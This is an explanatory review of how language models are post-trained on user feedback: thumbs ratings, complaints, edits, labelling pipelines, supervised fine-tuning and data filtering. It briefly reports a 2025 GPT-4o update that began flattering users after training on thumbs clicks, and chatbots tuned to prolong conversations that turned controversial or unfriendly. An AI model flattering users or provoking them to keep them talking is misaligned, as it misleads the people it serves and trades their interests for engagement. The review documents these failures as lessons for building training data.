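# Using human feedback to improve language models after training: the post-training methods and the user data each needs

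## What post-training changes and what users' records contain

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the web. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. The company that runs the assistant can record what users asked for, how they replied, which answers they rated, and what they changed before sending an email or running a piece of code. These records are an obvious source of training data for the next version, but an awkward one, because users were trying to get something done and mostly weren't thinking about teaching a model.

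*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the effect of post-training by comparing how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, completes the sentence with George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a definition of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

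### How a model assigns probabilities to responses

A model holds no stock of finished answers. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Write *x* for the context, meaning everything the model has to go on (the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the latest request), and *y* for the response. If *y* consists of the tokens w₁, w₂, … wₙ, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it, as Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues set out in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback methods:

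π(y | x) = π(w₁ | x) × π(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × π(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, a policy is any rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the context, the action is the response, and the policy is the language model being trained. Software usually generates a response by drawing one token at a time according to these probabilities, so the same request can produce two different emails.

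Products of this kind shrink quickly as responses get longer. If an email runs to 100 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, the probability of that exact email is 0.8 to the power of 100, or about two in ten billion. If training raises each token's probability from 0.8 to 0.82, a barely noticeable change for any single word, the email becomes about twelve times as probable. Researchers therefore compare responses by ratios and work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

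The model computes these probabilities using billions of stored numbers called weights, and training changes those weights. For each batch of examples, an algorithm calculates which way to move every weight to make the wanted text more probable, then moves them all slightly. No weight is used only for emails to landlords, so a change that makes those emails curter may make condolence letters curter too. This spillover lets a model learn from a sample of conversations and do better on others, but it also means that training on a narrow sample can make the model worse at unrelated tasks.

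Many methods guard against the damage with a reference model, a fixed copy of the policy, usually from before the current round of training. The ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) compares a response's probability under the current policy with its probability under the copy. In the example above, the ratio is about twelve. A KL penalty is proportional to the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses the policy now produces. It is subtracted from the reward, so a change to the policy improves the training objective only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty.

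### Where post-training falls in development

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company post-trains ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a pre-trained model to reproduce ideal responses written by people or existing models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The ratings reflect several considerations, including correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer.

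Lambert splits the reinforcement part further. For mathematics and much of programming, a program can check the answer and assign the reward. Other tasks, such as writing an email to a landlord, have no single correct answer, so the reward has to come from someone's judgement. Lambert calls training on such judgements preference fine-tuning. User-derived data (anything recorded from people using a deployed model) can contribute most to this kind of training.

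There is some dispute about how much post-training can change a model. One view is that it mainly draws out abilities the base model already has. Lambert supports this with the example of OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the post-training. But Lambert limits the view to post-training that uses little computing, because developers now use far more for this phase than they once did. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its R1 reasoning model, compared with 2.8 million to pre-train the underlying model, and the share has been growing since.

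### Annotators and users

For most of this history "human feedback" has meant feedback from annotators, people paid to judge or write responses under written guidelines. The standard example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, picked them with a screening test, gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. To collect comparisons it showed them between four and nine responses to one prompt and had them rank the lot. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a label for the better response. Even under these conditions two annotators agreed only 72.6% of the time. (A second group, which had taken no screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%.)

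Users usually see one answer and want to get on with their task, but ChatGPT occasionally shows two and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) examines the benefits and drawbacks of collecting these comparisons. Users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, which may concern subjects no annotator knows. But they have no obligation to choose carefully, and a company cannot check them as it usually checks annotators, by inserting test questions with known answers, because users decide what to ask. Annotators, on the other hand, may not know what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the prompts and could only infer the customer's intent from the text.

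Users also judge answers by their own needs, whereas annotators apply a common standard. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint is fair, but it doesn't justify making all pasta recipes vegan. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), which gives this example, used a model to sort critical feedback from real conversations by whether it should apply to everyone asking the same question. The model classified 47.9% as feedback that should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165 classifications.

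The feedback that does generalise seems to carry information a model would otherwise lack. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two models revise faulty responses with and without the feedback. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it, while the smaller one went from 26% to 53%. Another model judged whether the problems were fixed, and its judgments on these conversations matched human ones only a little better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The stronger evidence comes from responses the researchers had deliberately corrupted, where the kappa was 0.81. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate on these from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%. A model wrote that feedback, so these results show that accurate criticism helps, but not how often real users supply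 it.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) reports a related comparison on mathematics problems. The model trained on casual, user-style comments was 2.5 points less accurate than the one trained on professional, reviewer-style comments, but 5.8 points more accurate than the starting model. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment, so this is weak evidence about actual users.

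Production systems often combine annotators' judgements with signals from users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the models behind the invented characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators' preferences supply the main reward. Smaller models that predict user behaviour, such as whether the person continues the conversation within ten minutes, have a secondary role, because the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, while Meta could control what went into the annotated data. Many of the conversations the annotators judged came from real traffic, as did most of the prompts for InstructGPT. A model can therefore be trained on users' requests but on other people's judgements of the answers, so it helps to check whether a system's makers use "user data" to mean users' requests or users' reactions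 to the answers.

### The landlord email

In an invented record, a user asks for an email to a landlord about broken heating. The model writes draft A, which is long and opens by apologising for the bother. The user replies, "Shorter, and don't apologise". The model writes draft B. The user deletes its last sentence, an offer to talk by phone at any time, and gives a thumbs-up.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) splits conversations into triples (*x*, *y*, *o*), where *o* is the user's next message. Two more symbols stand for the other data a product can log.

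| Symbol | Meaning | In the landlord record |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | context | *x*₁ is the request; *x*₂ is the request, draft A and the user's reply |
| *y* | response | draft A, then draft B |
| *o* | the user's next message | "Shorter, and don't apologise" |
| *y′* | the response after the user's edits | draft B without its last sentence |
| *s* | rating | thumbs-up, or *s* = 1 (a thumbs-down would be 0) |

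Each context includes all of the previous one, so triples from the same conversation overlap. Kleine Buening and colleagues got about 50,000 triples from 14,000 conversations. The landlord record has only one complete triple, (*x*₁, A, *o*), because the user edited and rated draft B but didn't send a message after it.

A developer could take at least five kinds of training item from these few lines, and each requires an assumption about what the user meant.

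| Item | What it consists of | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A good response | draft B, or *y′*, as an answer to *x*₂ | the thumbs-up marks a text worth imitating |
| A pair | B better than A, or *y′* better than B | the user would have made the same choice with both in view |
| A rating | draft B with *s* = 1 | the thumb refers to the draft and not to the email as edited |
| A written correction | draft A with "Shorter, and don't apologise" | other people asking for such an email would want the same |
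| An edit | draft B with *y′* | the deleted sentence was a fault |

The last row has the same problem as the pasta example, because the log contains the deletion but not the reason for it. The user may have deleted the offer to talk at any time because it was padding that nobody needs, or because they dread phone calls.

Pairing A with B has a less obvious problem. A preference pair needs two responses to the same prompt, but the model wrote B only after reading the complaint. A developer can treat B as an answer to *x*₁ by assuming that the user wanted a short, unapologetic email all along. But the model might have produced anything like B only very rarely if it had been given *x*₁ alone.

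And the record stops at the thumbs-up. Whether the landlord repaired the heating appears nowhere in it.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy when the version of the model being trained produced the responses, and off-policy otherwise. If the company trains the model that wrote drafts A and B on this record, the record is on-policy. Once the update changes the weights, the record is, strictly speaking, off-policy for the next round, though after a small update the difference may hardly matter.

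The distinction matters because feedback concerns the response the user saw. A complaint about apologies helps correct a model that apologises. If the model being trained no longer apologises, or never did, the complaint addresses a mistake it would not make, and its actual mistakes receive no feedback. The distinction also matters mathematically, because reinforcement learning estimates how to improve a policy by averaging over that policy's own responses, and an average over another model's responses estimates a different quantity.

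Most public research draws on WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, so the answers come from a different model than the one being trained. Kleine Buening and colleagues used these conversations to train models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, although GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers. An exact correction would need the probabilities those two models gave to each token, which the dataset lacks, so the researchers used an approximation that they acknowledge is biased. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones written by Llama 3.1 8B, the model they meant to train. The new answers came from the right model, but the users had been reacting to ChatGPT's answers.

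A company with its own traffic can train often. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, serves a version of its Composer model, gathers users' reactions, trains on them and can release the result about five hours later. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that one reason for the speed is to keep training on-policy or nearly so. Off-policy training, they write, would make an already noisy objective harder to optimize and make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

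### From early dialogue systems to live traffic

Before today's assistants existed, research systems were already learning from their conversation partners. In 2016 and 2017, such systems answered questions and learned from the replies, including remarks such as "Yes, that's right!". *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains, in a chapter on learning with a human in the loop, that the motive is that a bot trained on a fixed dataset encounters different language when real people talk to it.

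*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes the fullest early attempt, a "self-feeding chatbot". During a conversation, the chatbot estimated how satisfied its partner was. When the estimate was high, it stored the partner's reply as an example to imitate. When the estimate fell below a threshold, it apologised, asked what it should have said, and stored the answer as an example of feedback to predict. Adding 60,000 examples of each kind improved the chatbot's dialogue regardless of how much conventional training data it had started with. The users were crowdworkers instructed to chat naturally, so the experiment did not test the method on people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

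Meanwhile, another line of work had relied on paid annotators. Researchers trained game-playing programs on human comparisons in 2017 and applied the approach to language models in 2019. InstructGPT developed it into the three-step method that others copied: supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, training a reward model (a model trained to predict which response annotators prefer) on 33,000, and reinforcement learning against that model on 31,000. Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Later in 2022, OpenAI announced ChatGPT and said it had used the same methods, with slightly different data collection.

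Most of the next innovations did not need users. Tie (2025), in *Large Language Models Post-training*, traces the development of post-training through direct preference optimisation in 2023, which needs no separate reward model, to DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Over the same years, examples written by other models replaced much of the human-written material for supervised fine-tuning.

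User data drew renewed attention in 2025, first because of a failed model update. In April, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. OpenAI thought the new signal had probably contributed. In September, Jin and colleagues argued for trying again with users' messages, which contain more information than clicks. They classified the messages in WildChat and found that 26.51% were renewed attempts at a request, with some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. They argued that extracting lessons from such messages had long been too hard, but that language models could now interpret them well enough to do it. The 2026 work of Kleine Buening and colleagues relies on the same ability.

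Part of this return reflects what companies choose to publish. Meta published its account of its chat characters in March 2026, but it had been releasing models trained on traffic from those characters since July 2024. Nie and colleagues found that the new model increased engagement in seven of eight week-long A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version.

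## Turning user behaviour into training labels

To train on a log, a developer has to turn what users did into labels, usually "good" or "bad", sometimes with an explanation. But people click, complain, copy and leave for many reasons, and the answer's quality is only one of them.

### Thumbs, emoji and side-by-side choices

Some products ask users why they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022, let users give a reason after a thumbs-down (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023).

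Users leave most responses unrated. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found in *Worth the Wait?* (2026) that about 6.0% of first answers get a thumbs-up and 2.8% a thumbs-down on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models at once. The ratings users do give are mostly positive. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the thumbs-up share was 75.7% in October 2024 and 73.4% in November.

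Visitors to compar:IA can also vote for one of the two answers or declare a tie, and they do so in 36% of conversations. They compare answers to the same prompt without knowing which model wrote which, but Chen and colleagues found that their votes still depend heavily on how the text reaches the screen, which makes the votes less clean as training labels. From March 2026, when a visitor asked something that a model had recently answered, the site randomly either had the model write a new answer, which unfolded on screen in the usual way, or replayed a stored one, which typically took 0.3 seconds to appear in full. For the same prompt, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a vote that wasn't a tie by 25.8 percentage points.

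Differences in wording don't explain this. Visitors cast decisive votes on 265 stored texts both when the text appeared gradually and when it appeared all at once. The same texts won 57% of those votes in the first case and 29% in the second. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings shifted the same way. A company that serves stored answers and trains on the reactions could push its model away from good text just because that text was shown all at once.

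Emoji reactions in messaging apps are harder to interpret than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because a heart might be a response to the answer, a joke in it, or the news the user has just shared. Meta has nonetheless trained on "love" reactions.

### Complaints, rephrasings and regeneration

Users often express dissatisfaction in their next message. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2026) labelled 535,737 rounds of work between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' messages were negative about the previous response, 3.5% were positive and 76.6% neutral. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's behalf. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%.

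Thumbs ratings are mostly positive and written feedback is mostly negative, but neither ratio measures how often the assistant did well. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) plausibly suggests that written feedback is mostly negative because correcting the model helps users get what they came for, while thanking it doesn't.

The gap between 20% and 45.7% is probably due in part to differences in definitions as well as in the products. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, counts a question that doubts one of the agent's choices as a correction, but doesn't count new information that the agent could not have had. Even a real complaint may be about something other than the response. In one of the Qwen team's examples, a user berates the assistant for failing to read a file that another program on the user's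 machine has locked.

When a log contains two similar requests in a row from the same user, the model may have misunderstood the first, or the user may have changed their mind. For example, the model made no mistake if a user asks for a login page with a "remember me" box, gets one, and then asks for automatic login instead.

Regeneration is a request for another answer to the same prompt. The user may have disliked the first answer, or may have wanted a second option, as with a poem or a list of names. In 2023 ChatGPT followed regeneration with a question about whether the new answer was better, worse or the same. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that 62.9% of 526 users surveyed in May 2023 had answered this question at least once. The two answers make a proper preference pair, unlike drafts A and B in the landlord record.

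### Copying, accepting, continuing and leaving

If the tenant copies draft B, the log shows that the text left the chat window but not where it went. The tenant may have sent it to the landlord or pasted it into another model for a second opinion.

Programming tools can follow the text further. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents wrote survived into commits, the changes a developer saves to the project. The rate was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code and 55.9% where person and agent shared the work. The researchers note that the higher rate may reflect better code or users who checked less. Security scans give some support to the second explanation. Code from the sessions left almost entirely to the agent introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per committed line as code that people wrote themselves.

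Whether a user continues or leaves is the easiest signal to log, because every conversation has it. In WildChat, users sent another message after 17.6% of first replies and 73.5% of later ones. A developer who treated leaving as disapproval would label more than four in five first replies as failures, even though many of those users presumably left because they had what they needed. Some users also leave because replies are slow. On compar:IA, Chen and colleagues found that doubling the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23.1%, and that most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations.

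A user who continues a conversation doesn't necessarily approve of the responses. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared chatbots that favoured responses likely to please users with chatbots that favoured responses likely to get a reply or prolong the conversation. The second group tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, possibly because provoking people keeps them talking.

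Finer traces of behaviour, such as reading time and gaze, may carry more information, though few products can track gaze. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found that they contributed much more than response length to a model that predicted which of two answers a user preferred.

### Extracting feedback from text

Developers can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so they have a language model label them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried this in 2024 on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 models. They defined five kinds of feedback: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. One of the researchers read 300 conversations, discarded the unsuitable ones, and found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Those 77 conversations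 contained 101 instances of feedback, including 37 rephrasings and nine instances of praise.

The researchers then gave the five definitions to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and asked it to quote each passage of feedback and name its category. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human reader's. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that were right) was 43%, and its recall (the share of real instances it found) was 58%. Some of the mismatches were debatable, and a second human reader agreed with the first only moderately well (a kappa of 0.65). When the researchers removed the definitions and asked for any passage that showed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched. Asking the model for its confidence didn't help, because it gave the top score to over 96% of passages.

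The method produced 173,859 examples from the whole collection, with about 15 negatives for every positive. Training a 7-billion-weight model on 8,448 of the positive examples improved it, but most of the improvement came from training on conversations of any kind. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model to its pre-trained version 78% of the time, while a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations won 75% of its comparisons. Two other automatic judges put the advantage of the extracted feedback over random conversations at four and six points.

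### The Qwen team's labelling pipeline

*The Verification Horizon* describes a more elaborate version of the same idea. The judge, a Qwen model given several pages of instructions, works through each conversation as follows.

1. Software first strips out system prompts, the assistant's reasoning and long tool output. It divides the rest into rounds, each with one user message and the complete response to it.
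2. For every message after the opening request, the judge decides whether the user is evaluating the previous response.
3. It assigns a polarity: positive, negative or neutral. A message that mixes praise and criticism is negative, and an ambiguous one is neutral.
4. It gives each negative message one of six reasons: a faulty implementation, a misunderstanding, an omission, work beyond what the user asked for, inefficiency, or poor presentation.
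5. It justifies the label in one to three sentences that quote the user's words.
6. It records its confidence as high, medium or low, and whether the user stated the judgement or only implied it.
7. It records whether the user's judgement was fair.

Polarity depends only on what the user expressed, even if the judge disagrees, and the judge records any disagreement in the fairness field. If the assistant writes a function that will call itself forever, and the user glances at it and replies that it looks fine, the polarity is positive and the fairness is "unreasonable". The instructions forbid using that round as a good example. The complaint about the locked file stays negative, but the instructions advise giving it less weight or discarding it.

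Whether a user's message counts as positive, negative or neutral feedback often depends on context. A pasted error message is negative if the user got it by running the assistant's code, and neutral if the assistant had asked to see it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' prompts, instead labels an error message pasted without comment "cannot judge". It also treats an apology in the assistant's next response as evidence that the user was dissatisfied, which is risky with a model that apologises too readily.

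The landlord record would be hard for the Qwen judge to label. "Shorter, and don't apologise" could be neutral, because a preference the user hadn't mentioned before counts as new information under the rules, or negative, because the team's examples of poor presentation include a user who wants a summary in a few paragraphs, with less fragmentation. The judge would also miss the pair of drafts. It marks a rejected response and its correction as a usable pair only if the conversation continues long enough to show that the user accepted the correction, and this user clicked a thumb instead of writing again.

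Across the engineers' conversations, the judge was highly confident in 81.8% of its negative labels and 18.7% of its neutral ones. It found 98.9% of the users' evaluations reasonable. That figure may not hold for less expert users, since these were senior engineers. It may also be too high, because the judge saw only summaries of what the assistant's tools had done and could easily miss a bug that the user had missed too. The Qwen team also reports that 60.8% of rounds in failed conversations were negative, against 7.6% in successful ones. But the same judge decided which conversations had failed, so this comparison tests its consistency more than its accuracy.

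The team trained models on the labelled data in three ways. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on every response, regardless of its label. The second method also imitated every response, but gave more weight to tokens that users had approved of and less to those they had criticised. The baseline solved 41.8% of tasks on average over three programming benchmarks. Reducing the weight of criticised responses to 0.8 raised that to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and dropping the criticised responses altogether gave 37.2%. The larger reductions probably hurt because a response that ends in a complaint can still contain many competent steps.

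The third method, Span-KTO, can push the model away from criticised work as well as towards approved work. For each stretch of text *S* that a user approved or criticised, it computes

r(S) = log [π(S | x) / π_ref(S | x)]

and compares the result with a running average over other stretches. Training raises *r* for approved stretches and lowers it for criticised ones, while the model goes on imitating the neutral text. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software bugs, Span-KTO solved 59.8% of tasks and the baseline 54.2%. On the company's internal Aone-bench the scores were 28.1% and 14.8%. The team compared the best saved version of each model, which may flatter all three methods. Still, a gain of this size would be hard to get from labels that were mostly noise.

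### How many labels are wrong

The Qwen judge's instructions say that it is better to miss a signal than to mislabel one, and some arithmetic shows why. Take 1,000 turns, of which 20% contain a complaint. A detector that catches 90% of complaints finds 180 of the 200. If it also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 800 turns, it flags 80 of those. Of the 260 turns it flags, only 180, or 69%, are real complaints. In general, if *p* is the share of turns with the feedback, *c* the share of real cases the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

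precision = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

| Turns with the feedback | Caught | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 71% |
| 20% | 90% | 2% | 92% |
| 3.5% | 90% | 10% | 25% |

Cutting false alarms to 2% removes most of the errors, while catching every complaint barely helps. The last row applies the original detector to praise, assuming praise is as common as the Qwen team found among its engineers. If a developer trained a model to imitate the responses this detector marked as praised, three-quarters of the examples would be responses that nobody had praised. With a strict threshold, the complaints that pass will tend to be the blunt ones, so polite users will have less influence on the model.

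All this assumes that someone knows which turns really contain a complaint, and usually that person is another reader of the transcript. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a manual review agreed with a model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases, but the reviewers worked from the same text as the model. Human readers don't always agree with each other either. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on an OpenAI study, reports that annotators judging interaction quality reached a kappa of just 0.13.

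Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used a better standard in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, labels from ChatGPT users who had themselves marked which responses dissatisfied them. The researchers tested whether a model could detect dissatisfaction from the user's next message, and scored it by average precision across all possible thresholds. Random guessing would score 17.8%, the share of messages that followed a dissatisfying response. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9%, and only 19.9% when it could also see the response. In one case, a user followed an explanation of a search function with an unrelated line of code, and the model apparently classified the change of subject as dissatisfaction. The best methods reached about 33%. The dataset is small, at 107 conversations, but the result suggests that users leave much of their dissatisfaction out of their messages, so no labelling model could find it there.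 Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) likewise found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that users' replies are informative about users but unreliable for training.

### Who gives feedback

Even perfect labels would describe only the users who leave a signal. Suppose an assistant satisfies 900 of its 1,000 users. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 5% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the log holds nine thumbs-up and five thumbs-down, and the assistant appears to have satisfied 64% of its users instead of 90%. The clicks alone are not enough to recover the true figure, which *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) tries to estimate statistically.

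In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users of ChatGPT were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak (0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1). Among the 78 respondents who had given no feedback, the most common reason (34.6%) was not knowing they could. The survey dates from ChatGPT's first six months. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through AI forums and screened some participants for having given feedback, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all users give it. The survey also didn't measure how people who gave no feedback would have rated the answers they received, which matters more for training than their age or experience.

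The richest logs also come from unusual users. The developers in *SWE-chat* were early adopters who had chosen to publish their sessions, and the Qwen team's engineers worked for the company that made the assistant.

Microsoft used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its Copilot assistant to find out which kinds of work AI does well. But people who do some tasks may be harsher critics than people who do others, as *Working with AI* (2025) points out. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the assistant had completed each user's task. This method covers users who never rate a response, but it depends on a model's reading of the conversation.

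## Supervised fine-tuning on selected conversations

The most direct way to use responses that a developer has labelled as good is to train the model to produce them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this with the same objective as pre-training, but on conversations the developer has chosen.

### The loss

Training needs a number that falls as the model gets better at producing the target. For a context *x* and a target response *y* made of tokens w₁ … wₙ, the SFT loss is

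L = − [log π(w₁ | x) + log π(w₂ | x, w₁) + … + log π(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

This loss equals −log π(y | x), so lowering it makes the whole response more probable. A token that the model already gives a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss, while a token at 0.05 adds 3.0. If the model would normally open the landlord email with an apology, the first words of draft B can therefore account for much of the loss.

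The sum covers only the assistant's words. The user's words are in *x*, which the model reads but isn't trained to predict. Lambert calls this prompt masking. A loss on the user's words would teach the model to write requests as users do, including their typos. Some researchers want a model that does this, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes models trained on the user's side of WildChat to play the part of a person talking to an assistant.

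Lambert describes two conventions for longer conversations: computing the loss on only the assistant's last response, or on all of its responses. In the landlord record, computing it on all of them would train the model to write draft A, which the user objected to. A developer who selects conversations because they ended well, then trains on every assistant turn, also trains on any earlier mistakes. For this record, it is safer to use the request, draft A and the complaint as context, and draft B as the only target.

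### From a raw log to a training set

Developers discard much of the conversation log before training, usually starting with personal and unsafe content. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of one million conversations, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove conversations with personal information but kept the unsafe ones for safety research. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 5% of the conversations, and the researchers found many harmful ones that it had missed.

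This filter matters more for a set of praised responses than for a random set. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended to praise the model for going along with requests it should have refused. Some users on LMSYS praised the model to coax it into going along with more such requests.

Removing personal details can damage the text. Software often replaces names with a marker. If draft B's greeting has a marker in place of the landlord's name, a model that imitates the draft may learn to write markers in emails. *MemBubble* (2026) describes a filter that drops every conversation containing a marker, since the marker may hide something important.

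Near-duplicates are a significant problem for SFT because it counts every example equally, and public logs contain large batches of requests that scripts sent using one template. *Flipping the Dialogue* counted seven-word sequences in WildChat's opening prompts and found one template in 81,196 conversations. Removing all the near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations. If the conversations using that template had been added back, they would have made up 17% of the data.

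Searching for exact copies catches little of this. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports how many conversations remain after each filter on a version of WildChat.

| Step | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Start, with toxic conversations already gone | 837,989 |
| Remove exact duplicates | 826,319 |
| Keep English only | 474,405 |
| Remove formulaic requests | 301,396 |

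A crude rule can remove much of the repetition among prompts. When prompts share their first 100 characters, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) keeps at most five of them.

The English-only step removed 43% of the conversations, and a model trained on the rest learns nothing from the people who wrote the removed ones. Topics also need checking, because the people in a public log may not resemble a product's users. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By the end of the periods they studied, generating text made up 55.3% of tasks in WildChat and 11.6% in Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

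*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of its open models, describes sorting WildChat by topic, then removing or reducing bare greetings and requests for images, which the model can't make. The team judged the effect by trying the model out, so the paper gives no figure for it. They also capped WildChat at 35% of the prompts for the preference stage that follows SFT, and a footnote suggests they did so because of their experience reading those prompts.

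The Olmo team also removed examples that overlapped heavily with test questions, since a model can score well on questions it has memorised. They removed answers that mentioned other developers because a model trained on ChatGPT's logs may otherwise introduce itself as ChatGPT.

### Where the target response comes from

The easiest training target to obtain is the answer already in the log. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that people had chosen to share on a public website. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that 125,000 conversations remained after cleaning. People presumably shared the ones they found impressive or funny, so the data was somewhat selected, but nobody rated the answers.

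Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 39,000 conversations with open models, selected by users' votes, and separately on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that a stronger model grades out of 10, the model trained on the vote-selected conversations scored 5.86 and the other scored 6.03. Llama 2 7B scored 3.95 before fine-tuning. Using answers written by stronger models seems to have helped slightly more than selecting answers by users' votes, although the stronger models' conversations also contained more text, 33 million tokens compared with 19 million.

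The alternative is to keep the user's prompt and get a better answer to it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors wrote answers to prompts that came partly from customers. Open recipes now mostly use stronger models to write the answers. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct include 302,406 WildChat prompts, about one in seven of the total, and the team replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1.

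To find out what each kind of data contributed, the Olmo team started with a mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one source at a time. Adding WildChat raised the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 30.9, the largest gain of the eight additions. The users' prompts in WildChat apparently improved the model's chat answers but little else. Most of the gain came from AlpacaEval, which uses a model to judge chat answers and on which the score rose from 5.8 to 19.2. The score for following precise instructions fell from 61.7 to 59.7.

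Even with the same prompts, results depend heavily on which model writes the answers. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 open models answer the WildChat prompts, then trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on 250,000 conversations from each of six of them. AlpacaEval scores ranged from 13.4 with answers from the 104-billion-weight Command R+ to 41.0 with answers from Qwen 2.5 72B. More data kept helping with most of the answering models, but the gains from ChatGPT's original answers tapered off quickly.

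Feuer and Hegde also combined 246,750 of the Qwen conversations with two smaller sets for general knowledge and algebra. This mix had about 40% as many examples as the one used for Tülu 3, but training on it led to a higher average score across nine benchmarks.

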